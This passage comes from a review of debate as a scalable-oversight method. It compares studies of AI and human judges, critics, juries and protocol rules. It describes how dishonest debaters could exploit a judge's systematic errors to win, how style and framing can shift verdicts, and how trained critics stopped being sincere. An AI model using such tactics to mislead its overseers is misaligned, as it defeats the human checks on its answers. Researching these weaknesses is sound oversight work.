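Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. In mathematics, debate looks less helpful when compared with giving the judge no arguments. Consultants persuaded judges to accept wrong solutions, and for the gpt-oss models debate only returned the judge to its performance with the bare answer. The smallest Qwen judge would have done better without either debate or consultancy. In the other four successful rows, debate beat both consultancy and no arguments, although the result for Qwen on code depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 7.

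On code and logic, debate helped the judge in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, but not in the two where the critic was no better. In the three that benefited, the judge's score after debate came within three points of the critic's own. Judges there accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Models were better at checking solutions than writing them in all five pairings, so that difference could not predict which pairings would benefit. Five pairings are few, and Elasky and colleagues call the link between a better critic and a gain from debate a hypothesis.

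They also read transcripts to see how judges reached correct verdicts. When the gpt-oss judge was correct, it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it had started to summarise what the two sides said. The judges that benefited nearly always did some checking of their own.

However, checking doesn't guarantee that the judge decides independently. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of answers it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop reflects harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely "rubber stamping" the critic. If so, a developer could skip the judge and use the critic's opinion as the reward. The judge is needed when the critic can't be trusted, but this experiment has few such cases,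 because the critic was free to agree and wasn't rewarded for attacking a sound solution. The same commenter said that this wasn't adversarial debate and looked more like a grader with extra steps. Elasky and colleagues accept that the setup is collaborative, but argue that this makes the comparison with open consultancy fairer.

Their result is good evidence that a weak judge can use the judgement of a better critic if that critic is sincere. Google DeepMind's trained critics stopped being sincere. An assessor should therefore also run the debates with a critic told to attack every solution, and count how many correct solutions the judge then rejects.

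### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues analysed 507 human judgments across five conditions. Each participant judged only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier ones. The ten topics included supersonic aviation and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic airliners had never existed. They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate and chose again.

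Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028), but it started below chance. If debate had only made people doubt themselves and toss a coin, accuracy would still have risen to 50%. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group, and 92 people tossing coins would reach 57.6% or more about 9% of the time. The consultancy group didn't improve, but it had started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve, and it heard from one speaker instead of two. Debate clearly improved people's answers on average, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from good arguments.

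In another condition, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, which is not significantly above chance. This is similar to the main result, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that what people learned carries over to related questions, but the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points.

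More confident judges were right more often. Of the judges who had read a debate on their own question, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A designer who lets judges leave debates undecided could use such a threshold, but many debates would then end without a verdict. At a threshold of 85, accuracy was 75% and only 27.6% of the judgments remained.

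AI judges had mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that chance can't explain. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models already knew most of the facts, so a debate had little to add. They also think the gap between debater and judge may need to be neither too small nor too large for debate to help. This fits the 2024 results, but they did not vary the gap deliberately. The human results count against this idea, because the gap was presumably widest for humans and they still benefited.

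When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true or false general belief, its average accuracy as a judge hardly changed after the debate, falling from 52.3% to 50.8%. An assessor who reported only that average would have missed two opposite changes. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges given the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for judges given the false one. In both groups, the debate reinforced the assigned belief, though this may be because the judges were following the prompt's instruction to hold it.

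### Mistakes a debater can aim for

A judge's average performance reflects typical debates, but a trained debater will look for unusual ones. The detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues measured how far style alone can move a verdict. Framing the case early, padding, fallacies and jargon each moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 7 to 11 percentage points, but only the pooled shift of 8.6 points was statistically significant.

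Noticing the manipulation seemed to help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu and colleagues asked about manipulation after the verdict, and people may more readily detect bias in the side they have just rejected.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues describe this as an effect of speaking order. But each story was run in only one order, with the truthful side speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so the two stories it opened may have been easier. Separating these explanations would require running each story in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with their debates.

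The study has no condition without a debate, so it can't show whether judges would have done better or worse alone. It is compatible with Carro and colleagues' result, because debate may improve the average verdict even if a debater with the right style can still shift it. If both sides learned the same style, the shifts might cancel out, but the training would still have gone into teaching style.

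*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues, in Carro and colleagues' summary, that systematic errors by the judge could allow dishonest debaters to win. Suppose a judge is wrong about 2% of small claims. If the errors are random, a dishonest debater gains little by steering the debate towards particular claims. But if the judge always gets the same kind of claim wrong, an argument that rests on 100 small claims has an 87% chance of including at least one of that kind. A dishonest debater who can predict which claim that is, and who can influence where the debate goes, may win nearly every time, even though the judge is 98% accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also calls such errors a weak point for debate, and looks for changes to the protocol that would partly compensate for them.

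This seriously limits tests without training. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results cover the average case and not the worst claims a debater could reach. An assessor could get closer to the worst case by searching the verdicts for kinds of claims the judge repeatedly gets wrong, then letting debaters choose to argue for claims of those kinds.

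### Adding more judges

Voudouris and colleagues suggest that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. The majority would still be wrong 10% of the time if all the judges made the same mistakes, however many judges there were.

Carro and colleagues' best result with human judges came from voting weighted by confidence. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028), and simple majority voting gave 62.5%. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who had already given their verdicts. Individually, those people were right 61.3% of the time, so weighted voting added about four points, and most of the rise came from the debate. With around 72 groups, four points could easily be chance. Khan and colleagues' much larger gain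 from combining verdicts is better evidence for adding judges, though it came from debates about stories whose text the judges couldn't see.

Letting people talk to each other didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Discussion with two AI judges didn't significantly help either.

Discussion made panels of AI judges less accurate when the judges were copies of one model. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% for copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority tended to give in. In panels of three without a required consensus, those who were right gave in more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%). Panels drawn from five different models, with different personas, reversed this pattern. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of this kind from 58.3% to 64.3%. Going from three judges to seven made no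 reliable difference in any arrangement. The diverse panels differed in both model and persona, so it's unclear which mattered. The practical lesson for developers who use AI judges is to let them vote separately before spending money on more copies.

### Testing one rule against another

Nearly all of these experiments compare debate with no debate. They can show that a particular format helps a particular judge, but not whether recursion, cross-examination or judge questions would have helped more. For example, Carro and colleagues' debaters took three simultaneous turns, and the results don't show what a saved copy of a debater would have revealed under questioning.

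A few experiments changed only one rule. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one turn and three, or between simultaneous and alternating turns. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the pairings that benefited from debate, the judge gave the same verdict with or without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. In preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B, they also found that letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy. Khan and colleagues had found the same with human judges. None of these debaters had been trained to debate. Without that training, a model may use rebuttals poorly, and a dishonest debater that was never penalized for vagueness may not yet have learned to be vague. When Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters in 2026, an extra turn helped a weakened judge.

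A rule meant to stop a trick can be tested only against debaters who use the trick. The shifting iceberg in the physics debates came from people who were trying hard to win. A test of cross-examination should therefore use dishonest debaters who are told to change what their words mean between rounds, or arguments in which the meanings change, and run the same questions with and without saved copies. A test of recursion should include some arguments with flaws that are easy to find and some with flaws that are hard to find.

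Assessing a recursive debate also takes two measurements, while a linear transcript takes one. The assessor has to record whether the judge was right about the last small claim and whether the debater who won it was right about the original question. The judge can be right about the claim while the winner is wrong about the question, because the honest debater chose the wrong claim to attack. If the assessor records only who won, this failure by the debaters will look like a failure by the judge, even though better judges wouldn't fix it.

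Such comparisons need more data than most of these studies collected. If judges are 75% accurate under one rule and 80% under another, an experiment needs roughly 1,100 independent verdicts under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Carro and colleagues' largest human condition had well under 200 verdicts. Using the same questions under both rules reduces the number needed, and AI judges make it practical to collect that many, but their results may not hold for people. Khan and colleagues' human judges did better than their AI judges under every set of rules, and in Carro and colleagues' experiment, the results for human and AI judges differed on whether debate helps at all.
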